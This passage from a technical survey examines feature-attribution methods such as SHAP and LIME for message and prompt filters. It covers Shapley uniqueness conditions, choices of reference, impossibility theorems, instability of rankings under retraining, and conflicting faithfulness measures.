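|S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the name, the sets that matter are the account number alone, with a share of 1/6, and the account number with the destination, with a share of 1/3. Adding the name raises the score by 0.6 in both cases, and half of 0.6 is 0.3.

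### The conditions that single it out

Many rules divide a score into shares that add up to it exactly. For example, always adding the name first would give the name 0 and the account number 0.6. Lundberg and Lee argue for the Shapley value on the grounds that it is the only rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

Their first condition, *local accuracy*, requires the starting value and the contributions to add up to the score. *Missingness* requires a feature absent from the message to contribute zero. *Consistency* requires that if a feature adds at least as much to the score in a second classifier as in the first, whatever other features are present, its contribution is not smaller in the second.

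They stated that these three conditions were enough. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample. Crediting features in one fixed order satisfies all three conditions, but it can give different contributions to two features that have the same effect in every combination. The proof therefore also needs *symmetry*, which requires two such features to get the same contribution. After limiting symmetry and consistency to the features present in the message, van Batenburg proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

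Only symmetry rules out splitting the 0.6 into 0 and 0.6, so the equal division between the name and the account number comes from a principle of fair treatment. The classifier itself adds 0.6 in a single step and never adds 0.3. A defender can reply that an explanation with one number per feature has to divide the 0.6 somehow, and that equal shares for equal roles are easier to justify than any other division.

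*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) uses an older list of conditions that includes *linearity*, which means that if a score is the sum of two others, each input's contribution to it is the sum of that input's contributions to the other two. This helps with a filter such as Sentra-Guard, whose score is a weighted sum of three opaque components. The operator could divide each component among the words of the prompt, multiply each word's share by the component's weight, and add up the results for each word. If the filter blocked a chemist's question about a bomb calorimeter, the operator could then see the contribution assigned to "bomb".

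Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in this way. They described a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither, and asked 30 people to divide the 2 between the symptoms. In a second test, 52 people divided a $5 prize among three men who had scored 5, 4 and 0, where the highest score determined the prize. SHAP matched the most common answers much better than LIME or DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks.

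SHAP gives 1 to each symptom, and $3, $2 and $0 to the three men. The men's case has the same form as SurePath AI's rule of taking the highest of several grades, so SHAP can divide a score that involves no addition. The tests support SHAP as a way of sharing credit, but participants weren't asked to predict the score from the explanation. A reader of the sickness example might expect the score to drop from 2 to 1 if the patient loses the cough, but it would rise to 5.

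LIME and SHAP are more closely related than they look. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's linear fit produces Shapley values if one drops the limit on the number of features and weights each altered copy by

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where k is the number of features left in the copy and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight becomes infinite for the full message and for the empty one, so the fit has to match both scores exactly. In the example, the other six copies all get a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. This version, *Kernel SHAP*, replaces LIME's measure of closeness with a formula derived from the conditions.

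### Three ways to remove a feature

The Shapley formula needs the score for every combination of features, but most classifiers can't run on a message with a feature missing, so something has to replace it. Chen, Covert and colleagues, who include the developers of SHAP, describe three main options in their 2022 review, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. In the formulas, x_S stands for the features kept, with their values in the message, and R for the features removed.

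The simplest is a *fixed reference* x′, which supplies the values of the removed features:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R).

The calculation above used this option, but the choice of reference can be arbitrary. The review describes a linear model with a feature for gender and a reference in which every feature is zero. Being male contributes nothing to a man's score if men are coded as 0, but −10 if they are coded as 1, even though both versions of the model give every person the same score.

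The second option draws the removed values from real messages, *independently of the features that stay*, and averages the scores:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

E stands for the average and X_R for values taken from a randomly chosen message. Researchers call the results marginal or interventional Shapley values. For a score that is a plain sum, these values are the contributions measured from the average message.

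The third draws the removed values *given the features that stay*, so only from messages that share those features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The results are called conditional, or observational, Shapley values. If a message contains an account number, this method fills in the customer name as it typically occurs in messages with account numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the second and third options agree only if the features are statistically independent, which is unusual in real messages.

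Suppose the example company's records show that half of all messages go to unapproved destinations, and that these messages, and no others, have a file attached. The classifier ignores attachments. Suppose also that half of the messages contain a customer name, that names and account numbers always occur together, and that they are equally common for both kinds of destination. The three methods then explain the same score of 0.9 as follows:

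| Removed features | Starting value | Name | Account number | Destination | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Drawn independently | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Drawn given the rest | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each of the three rows adds up to 0.9 and meets the Shapley conditions. The last row credits the attachment because knowing about it is as informative as knowing the destination. A sender could not lower the score by removing the attachment.

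In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) concluded from such differences that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning if analysts can apply it with different definitions of an absent input. They recommend the fixed reference and proved a separate uniqueness result for it. Chen and Guo follow this recommendation for financial text. In their 2022 review, Chen and colleagues prefer the other two options because a single neutral reference may not exist.

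The analyst also has to choose which output to divide. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature can differ between a model's probability, its log-odds and its yes-or-no decision, and that a feature's contribution can even change sign. In the example, suppose the company blocks messages that score 0.6 or more, and the analyst divides the decision (1 for "block", 0 for "allow") instead of the score. The name and the account number get 0.5 each and the destination gets nothing, because the block requires only the first two. With a threshold of 0.8, the block requires all three, and each gets a third. Somebody who wants to know why a message was stopped may find these numbers more relevant than the division of the score.

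### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the second and third options for removing features answer different questions. Drawing a removed feature's values independently of the other features shows what the model itself uses, so the explanation is true to the model. If the values are drawn given the other features, the explanation also reflects how the features occur together, which makes it true to the data.

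They show the difference on US health survey records of 25,535 people, with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model doesn't use body mass index, so the independent method gives it no credit. The conditional method gives it some because it is correlated with waist circumference and the other features. This can be useful to an auditor who suspects that a model discriminates through a substitute for a protected characteristic, and who wants the characteristic to appear on the list even though the designers left it out.

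"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends staying true to the model when explaining a refusal to the person refused. Its experiment used a linear model trained on a large set of loans from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict default. For each applicant, the features were ranked by contribution, and the top features were then set to their average values one after another, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much further with the ranking from the independent method. This is expected because, in a linear model, that method's contribution equals the change in the prediction from moving a feature to its average. The conditional ranking sometimes included a feature that the model barely used, so changing it had little effect. A person relying on such a ranking to get a message past a filter would waste effort in the same way.

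Their second experiment supports the conditional method. Using real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the independent ranking did. This is useful to a biologist looking for genes to test, who cares little about which ones a particular model picked. However, a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes did about as well with the independent method and took seconds to fit, while the calculations for the conditional method took six hours on a laptop.

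The explanation of a block is closer to the loan case, because the sender was affected by this particular classifier. The independent method has a cost, though. It scores combinations that may never occur in practice, such as a customer name from one message next to an account number where none would normally appear, and the classifier may behave oddly on them. (Whether contributions that are true to the model also identify causes is a separate question.)

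### Words, masks and phrases

Messages don't share a fixed set of columns as spreadsheet rows do, so an average message is hard to define. Methods for text usually hide words instead. SHAP's software replaces hidden text with the special mask symbol that many language models are trained with or, if the model has none, with an ellipsis. According to its documentation, it can also replace several consecutive hidden pieces with a single mask. Hiding words is a version of the fixed reference, with a blank or masked message as the reference.

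*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) applies the procedure to a classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe. SHAP hides different sets of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes, and records how the probability of "unsafe" changes. Since a long word may consist of several tokens, the method then adds up the contributions within each word and labels words above a cut-off as unsafe. These labels are easy to read, but unlike the contributions, they can't be added up.

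Hiding a single word can make a sentence strange or reverse its meaning, as hiding "not" does in "do not send the password". Chen and Guo avoid this by swapping whole phrases for neutral ones. In their example, FinBERT, a language model for financial text, rates sentences from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). It gives 0.94 to a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter and −0.04 to a reference sentence mentioning a financial statement for the year. "Strong" contributes 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and the reference to the quarter −0.02, which add up to the difference of 0.98. These numbers are easy to interpret because the reader can see the exact wording of the reference sentence. But somebody has to write a suitable reference for each sentence, and a filter that handles thousands of messages an hour would have to automate that step.

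Treating phrases as features can also remove the need to divide joint effects. If the analyst treats the customer name and the account number in the example as one feature, that feature gets 0.6 and the destination gets 0.2. Each contribution then equals the fall in the score when that feature is removed. One of SHAP's programs groups words automatically. It builds a tree of related words and divides the score among the branches, then within them. This yields *Owen values*, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. According to SHAP's documentation, Owen and Shapley values are the same for linear models. They can differ for other models, so the choice of grouping also affects the list of contributions.

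Word-level contributions seem well suited to explaining false positives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP to a classifier of toxic comments and found that, in comments wrongly flagged as toxic, SHAP sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term that was not abusive in context. *Beyond Accuracy* treats this as a weakness of SHAP, but SHAP may equally be showing a real weakness in the classifier, which an operator would want to find. Telling which is the case would take a further test, such as replacing the word and running the classifier again.

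### The cost of exact contributions

An exact Shapley value requires the classifier's score for every combination of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Three features have 8 combinations and 20 have about a million. If each word is a feature, a 50-word message has about 10¹⁵, and a classifier that handles a thousand messages a second would need more than 35,000 years to score them all.

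Shortcuts exist for some classifiers. In a linear model, the independent method gives each feature a contribution equal to its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For models made of decision trees, the program TreeSHAP computes exact results in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of reference examples, according to the 2022 review. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that efficient exact methods exist for linear models, single trees and tree ensembles that output a number, with either a fixed reference or independent draws. For several kinds of neural network, the problem is intractable even with a fixed reference, the simplest case. The conditional method can be intractable even for a single decision tree.

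Most text classifiers are neural networks, so the contributions of their inputs are estimates. One approach averages over a sample of the possible orders. Another fits Kernel SHAP to a sample of the altered copies. Both need many runs of the classifier for each message, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for large language models. Treating sentences or phrases as single features reduces the number of runs.

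Sampling errors don't show in the total. Suppose an analyst samples ten orders for the example and, by chance, the name comes before the account number in seven of them. The name then gets 0.18 and the account number 0.42, but with the destination's 0.2 and the starting value, they still add up to exactly 0.9. According to the 2022 review, the standard form of order sampling and Kernel SHAP always match the total, and for methods that don't, a final step can spread the discrepancy evenly over the features. A careful user would repeat the estimate with new samples to check whether the ranking holds.

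Filters that have to respond immediately can do most of the computation in advance. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict the contributions in a single step for fraud detection, where systems have milliseconds to respond. Because the explanation is then itself the output of a trained model, its accuracy needs to be checked against slower estimates, as theirs was.

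### What defenders claim, and what they leave open

The best evidence for these methods comes from finding faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to distinguish posts from two online discussion groups, on Christianity and on atheism. Its accuracy was 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism group. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). From the explanations, online workers with no training in machine learning usually identified the second classifier as the better one, even though the first was more accurate on the posts.

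Other workers improved the first classifier by marking words in its explanations that it should ignore. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained versions did much better on the web pages. An operator could do the same with a data filter that had learned to react to a department's email signature.

In a smaller test, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. In all these tests, the readers were looking for general faults in a classifier and saw several explanations. The sender of a blocked message usually gets at most one explanation and cannot retrain the classifier.

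Defenders also value having one format for every classifier. A company that runs a scorecard, a tree ensemble and a neural network can report all three as a starting value plus contributions. It can then compare what the classifiers rely on, if their scores are on the same scale and their references match. The common format doesn't change the explanation of a classifier that is already additive. For a scorecard without a cap, for example, the Shapley contributions measured from an empty message are the scorecard's points.

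The developers claim fairly little for a single list. Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation that is accurate near one message may not hold for the classifier as a whole. Lundberg and Lee's theorem applies once the analyst has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, but gives no method for deciding. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, partly because of a proof that none can meet every reasonable requirement at once. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind a list. The 2022 review asks users of Shapley values to state at least how they removed features, which reference data they used, how they estimated the contributions and whether the estimates had stabilized. For the blocked message in the example, two sentences would be enough. The contributions divide the score, not the decision, and compare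 the message with one that has no customer name, no account number and an approved destination. The calculation covered all eight combinations, so it involved no sampling.

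## The view that dividing a score does not describe the classifier

Consider three filters that score the same features. Each starts at 0.1, adds 0.2 if a message is going to a destination the company has not approved, and blocks at 0.7 or above. They differ only in how they treat a customer name and an account number:

- The *both-needed* filter, which is the classifier from the Shapley example, adds 0.6 only if the message contains both.
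- The *either-enough* filter adds 0.6 if the message contains at least one of them.
- The *additive* filter adds 0.3 for each.

A message with all three features scores 0.9 in every filter and gets the same Shapley explanation, 0.9 = 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2. In the either-enough filter, the 0.6 goes to whichever of the name and the account number is added first, rather than second, so each still averages 0.3 over all orders.

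The filters respond very differently when the sender edits the message:

| Change to the message | Both-needed | Either-enough | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, blocked | 0.9, blocked | 0.9, blocked |
| Delete the name | 0.3, allowed | 0.9, blocked | 0.6, allowed |
| Delete the name and the account number | 0.3, allowed | 0.3, allowed | 0.3, allowed |
| Use an approved destination | 0.7, blocked | 0.7, blocked | 0.7, blocked |

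A sender who reads that the name contributed 0.3 would expect a score of 0.6 without it. This is correct only for the additive filter. With the either-enough filter, the message would still be blocked after the sender deleted the name.

Critics of post-hoc explanations think such cases are typical of complicated classifiers. They accept that the contributions divide the score correctly, but deny that a reader can work out from them what the classifier does. Günther, Szabados and colleagues conjecture in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) that a classifier must already be simple if it has useful explanations of this kind for every input.

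### How many classifiers share an explanation

Fully describing a filter with three yes-or-no features takes eight scores, but the explanation has only four numbers, so it leaves much of the filter's behavior unspecified. With 20 features, the explanation has 21 numbers, while a full description takes about a million scores.

The gap is large enough to hide almost anything. The following two filters also give the example message a score of 0.9 and the explanation 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2:

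| Features present | Filter P | Filter Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Name | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Account number | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Destination | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Name and account number | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Name and destination | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Account number and destination | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All three | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Deleting the name raises the score to 1.0 in filter P and lowers it to 0 in filter Q. Any weighted average of P and Q has the same explanation as both filters, so the explanation alone is consistent with any score from 0 to 1 after the deletion.

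LIME gives slightly more information. If all altered copies of the message count equally, it gives the same contributions for the both-needed, either-enough and additive filters, but different starting values of −0.05, 0.25 and 0.10 respectively. If each removed item halves a copy's weight, the name's contributions are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, in the same order. This ranking is correct, because deleting the name matters most in the both-needed filter and least in the either-enough filter. But a sender sees the list for only one filter. In the either-enough filter, 0.2 looks like a modest contribution, even though deleting the name will achieve nothing.

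Günther and colleagues give a general definition of what a reader learns from an explanation. Many classifiers are consistent with what a reader knows from a classifier's type and its score for one input. The explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. It is *informative* if the remaining set of classifiers is less complex, meaning less able to fit random noise. An explanation can therefore rule out infinitely many classifiers and still be uninformative, if those that remain can fit noise just as well.

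Günther and colleagues proved that, by this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about trees with few levels. How much a reader can learn from a list therefore depends on what else they know about the classifier, such as whether it is additive. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust the classifier is, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the input. Their proofs concern tabular data, but there is no reason to think that classifiers of free text are simpler.

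An owner can also use this freedom deliberately and build a model whose post-hoc explanations mislead.

### Listing interactions

The most direct repair is to report the interaction as well. If the contributions of single items are measured from the empty message and the pair gets its own entry, the three filters no longer look alike:

| Entry | Both-needed | Either-enough | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
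| Starting value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Name | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Account number | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Name with account number | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Destination | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A reader can predict the score without the name by removing every entry that mentions the name and adding up the rest. This gives the correct scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. A positive pair entry means that the items count for more together than separately, and a negative one means that they overlap.

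The drawback is length, since a message of 50 words has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. If the list stops at pairs but the classifier has effects that need three words, different classifiers can again have the same list. If the list includes groups of every size, it has an entry for every combination of words and is equivalent to a complete table of the classifier's behaviour.

Interaction values are therefore most practical when a filter has only a few detectors or an operator reports only the largest values. For the both-needed filter, one sentence saying that the name and the account number count only when they appear together would be more useful than the two entries of 0.3.

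### Predicting the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for numerical features, such as a message's length. The result covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if it satisfies local accuracy, introduced earlier, with the average score over the reference inputs as the starting value. It is *linear*, in the paper's sense, if, whenever the score is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the contribution that its own term would get alone. SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the score's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the reference to the input.

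The theorem concerns a user who sees only the contributions and has to choose between two descriptions of the classifier near the current input, for example that the score rises as the message gets longer or that it falls. For any rule the user follows, its lowest success rate on any rising classifier and its lowest success rate on any falling classifier add up to at most 100%. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 50% and 50%, as does always answering "rises", with 100% and 0%.

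Suppose a classifier uses only one feature, message length. The contribution of length is then the message's score minus the average score over the reference inputs. If two classifiers both give a message 0.5 and both average 0.3 over the reference inputs, the contribution is 0.2 for both. Yet at that message's length, one classifier's score can be rising with length while the other's is falling, and the contribution doesn't distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, whatever a classifier does near the input, changing it elsewhere, where some of the reference inputs lie, can give the contribution any value.

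The theorem requires a feature that can vary continuously around its current value, a reference that includes values further away, and a type of classifier whose score function can bend as needed. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and the contributions for a linear model do show how its score responds. The theorem as stated does not cover yes-or-no detectors, but filters P and Q show that they have much the same problem.

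A positive contribution therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the score, and a contribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect, though lists of contributions are commonly read in both ways. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the values.

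The theorem is about the worst classifier of a given type, but training may produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, and a suitable reference, they proved that the sign of the contribution disagrees with the direction of the score between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test inputs. To find the true answer for a feature, they made 20 copies of the input, changed only that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They asked two questions:

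- Does the output tend to be higher when the feature increases or when it decreases?
- Does the output vary unusually strongly when the feature changes?

They tried to answer the first question using the sign and size of the contribution, and the second using only its size, with 40 different cut-offs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost every dataset. LIME and methods based on the score's local slope did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no better than guessing on images.

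The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, which measures a feature's effect relative to typical inputs, not the effect of a small change. But the results were similar when the researchers changed features by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range. People also use SHAP to decide which way to change a feature. None of the experiments used text, where a sender is more likely to delete a word than adjust a number.

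Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the classifier on altered inputs. They also calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the score cannot change by more than the feature does, and one wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the score by more than 1%. If it can, the score must differ from its old value over a stretch of the range, and random runs are likely to hit that stretch. By their formula, five runs would detect the effect of a single feature with 92% probability. For ten features changing together, exceeding 90% would take about 20,000 runs.

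Often the question about a blocked message is just whether it would pass without the name, and one run of the classifier is enough to find out. Testing every combination of three removable items takes eight runs, including the original message, and the results fully distinguish the three filters. But direct testing covers only the changes somebody thought to try, whereas a list of contributions at least includes every feature.

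### Credit for features that cannot affect the decision

In all three filters, a message with a name and an account number scores at least 0.7 whatever its destination. The destination therefore did not affect whether the message was blocked, yet the explanation attributes 0.2 of the score to it. This is a fair description of the score, but a reader could easily mistake it for a reason for the decision.

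*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines this distinction precisely. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise. For the filter that blocks a message exactly when it contains both the name and the account number, those two features form the only minimal sufficient set for a block, so the destination is irrelevant.

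Dividing the decision instead of the score would give the destination zero here, but this doesn't work in general. Huang and Marques-Silva found the same fault in classifiers that output only a yes or a no. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes one with four features, which outputs "yes" only if the fourth feature is present and exactly one of the other three is missing. An input with all four features gets a "no", and the first three guarantee this by themselves. The fourth is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.17, while each of the three relevant features gets −0.12.

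Huang and Marques-Silva argue that the calculation goes wrong because it averages over inputs unlike the one being explained. When one of the first three features is missing, the fourth can turn a "no" into a "yes", and it gets credit for this even though this input has all three. They extended the example to any larger number of features, so the fault isn't limited to tiny classifiers.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one, but not that this is common. With ten yes-or-no features, they prove that it happens for some input in at least 2²⁴⁷ − 1 classifiers, a tiny share of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible ones. They call their lower bounds fairly loose, so the true share may be much larger. Their calculations also treat every combination of features as equally likely, but in real messages some combinations are more common than others.

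A defender of Shapley values could reply that the two sides mean different things by importance. The fourth feature does raise the chance of a "yes" for someone who doesn't yet know the others, and the Shapley value correctly measures an average of such effects. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that the method's early advocates also promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get zero. The disagreement is partly about whether "influence" refers to one particular input or to inputs in general, and a person who asks why a message was blocked is usually asking about that particular input.

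*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with two features, A and B. The score is 1 whenever A is present. Without A, it is 1.5 if B is present and −0.5 if B is absent. For an input with both features, A alone guarantees the score of 1, and B is irrelevant. The average score over the four combinations is 0.75. Knowing only that A is present raises the average to 1, and knowing only that B is present raises it to 1.25. A therefore gets 0.25 when it is added first and −0.25 when it is added second, which averages to 0. B gets 0.5 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, which averages to 0.25. B still gets more than A if the starting point is an input with neither feature, since A then gets 0.5 and B gets 1.

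These critics still use Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the rule that assigns a value to each set of features before the division begins. SHAP uses the average score when those features are fixed. The proposed replacement uses whether the set is sufficient for the decision, as in studies of voting power, where a voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. If a sufficient set counts as 1 and any other set as 0, A gets 1 and B gets 0, as the critics think they should. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), the new values can be calculated for any classifier if one can decide whether a set of its features is sufficient.

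Huang and Marques-Silva note that deciding whether a feature is relevant is fast for decision trees but very hard for many other classifiers. For a neural network that reads free text, one would have to rule out every possible wording of the rest of the message.

The correction also leaves the original problem unsolved. Applied to the block in the opening example, it gives 0.5 to the name, 0.5 to the account number and 0 to the destination for all three filters. The destination no longer gets undeserved credit, but the sender still can't tell whether deleting the name would be enough. The minimal sufficient sets themselves would show this. For the either-enough filter there are two, the name alone and the account number alone, so the sender has to delete both. For the other two filters there is one set containing both items, so deleting either is enough. (These two filters block exactly the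 same messages at a threshold of 0.7, even though their scores differ.)

### Rankings that change with retraining

Suppose that names and account numbers always occurred together in a company's past messages. The three filters then give every past message the same score, so testing on those messages could not show which filter is better. Retraining could replace one with another, or produce a filter that adds 0.6 for the name and ignores the account number, or one that does the reverse. The most important feature would change even though the filter treated every past message as before.

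Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem in May 2026. They consider rankings of features by importance and define three desirable properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger importance.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It is *complete* if it decides the order of every pair. (This is unrelated to completeness in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns sums.)

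No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can produce models that order two features in opposite ways. A complete ranking must put either the name or the account number first. If it puts the name first, stability requires the same order for every retrained model. But some of those models give more importance to the account number, so the ranking is not faithful to them. The same argument applies if the account number comes first. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

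The theorem's condition is likely to hold when two features are strongly correlated and about equally useful, so that chance in training decides which one the model relies on. In a breast cancer dataset, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed places at a rate of 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. Correlation alone is not enough. Another pair in that dataset, with a correlation of 0.82, changed places at a rate of only 2% because one feature was clearly more important. In loan data from LendingClub, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

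To estimate how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of correlated features reversed order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among larger ones. Since one pair is enough to make a dataset unstable, the 68% doesn't mean that most rankings change, or that the top feature usually does.

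These results concern importance across a whole model, measured by averaging the size of each feature's contribution over many inputs, so they don't directly apply to the explanation of one message. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single cases should be at least as unstable on average, but this depends on a simplifying assumption. They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on which model was explained. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, also found that SHAP explanations of individual inputs can change considerably when features are correlated or the model is updated slightly.

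Content filters need regular retraining, which can change the explanation for a message even when the decision stays the same. A sender who asks about a block a month after the first explanation could get a different one, and might reasonably suspect that the operator had made up the first.

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging each feature's contribution across them. Interchangeable features then come out roughly equal, so the report can list them as tied instead of ranking them. In their simulations, averaging 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%. On the breast cancer data, the reversal rate for the most unstable pair fell only from 45% to 30%.

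Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know which features are useful for a task, or an auditor who wants findings that will still hold after the next update. It suits the sender of a blocked message less well, because the average describes a group of models, only one of which blocked the message. If the filter in use adds 0.6 for the name and ignores the account number, the averaged list could still give both items 0.3. If the sender deleted the account number because of that list, the filter would still block the message.

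## Tests of whether explanations match the classifiers they describe

Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the message and checking whether the score responds as the explanation implies. An explanation can do well on one of their many measures and badly on another, even though the measures sound interchangeable. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that an explanation is faithful unless they know which test it passed.

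### Three measures of faithfulness

In the formulas below, s is the classifier's score, x is the message and φ is the list of contributions. *Infidelity* measures how badly the list predicts the effect of changes:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here, I is a change to the message, and x − I is the message after the change. If the change deletes a customer name and an account number, φ · I is the sum of their two contributions, the fall in the score that a reader would expect. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. The tester chooses a set of changes and averages the squared errors, so zero is a perfect result.

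The other two measures apply to a selection R of features, such as the highlighted words in a prompt or the top entries of a list:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only the selected features remain. It should be low, because a good selection is enough to keep the score up. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the tester deletes only the selected features. It should be high, because the classifier is supposed to depend on them.

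The both-needed, either-enough and additive filters from the previous section respond differently when a sender deletes the customer name or the account number. Their Shapley contributions for the example message are nevertheless the same, at 0.3 each for the name and the account number and 0.2 for the destination.

| Test | Both-needed | Either-enough | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, deleting one item at a time (low is good) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
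| Sufficiency of the name (low is good) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Comprehensiveness of the name (high is good) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sufficiency of name and account number | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Comprehensiveness of name and account number | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Infidelity is zero for the additive filter, where the list is exact. It is the same for the other two filters, although the list understates the effect of deleting the name in the both-needed filter and overstates it in the either-enough filter.

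In the either-enough filter, the name does well on sufficiency because it keeps the score at 0.7 by itself. It does poorly on comprehensiveness because the account number keeps the score up when the name is removed. The both-needed filter gives the reverse result. If the selection contains both items, the two measures give the same numbers for all three filters, so they don't distinguish the filters.

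### Why the measures disagree

In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a classifier with four yes-or-no features that gives a score of 20 when all are present. Deleting only the first feature lowers the score by 12, and deleting only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. They compared three lists of contributions, using the top two features of each list as its selection:

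| Contributions | Selected features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list is best on one measure. The first list gives the exact effect of deleting any one feature, but it ranks last on the other two measures, partly because its two selected features produce a score of only 1 by themselves. The classifier is also an ordinary one, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

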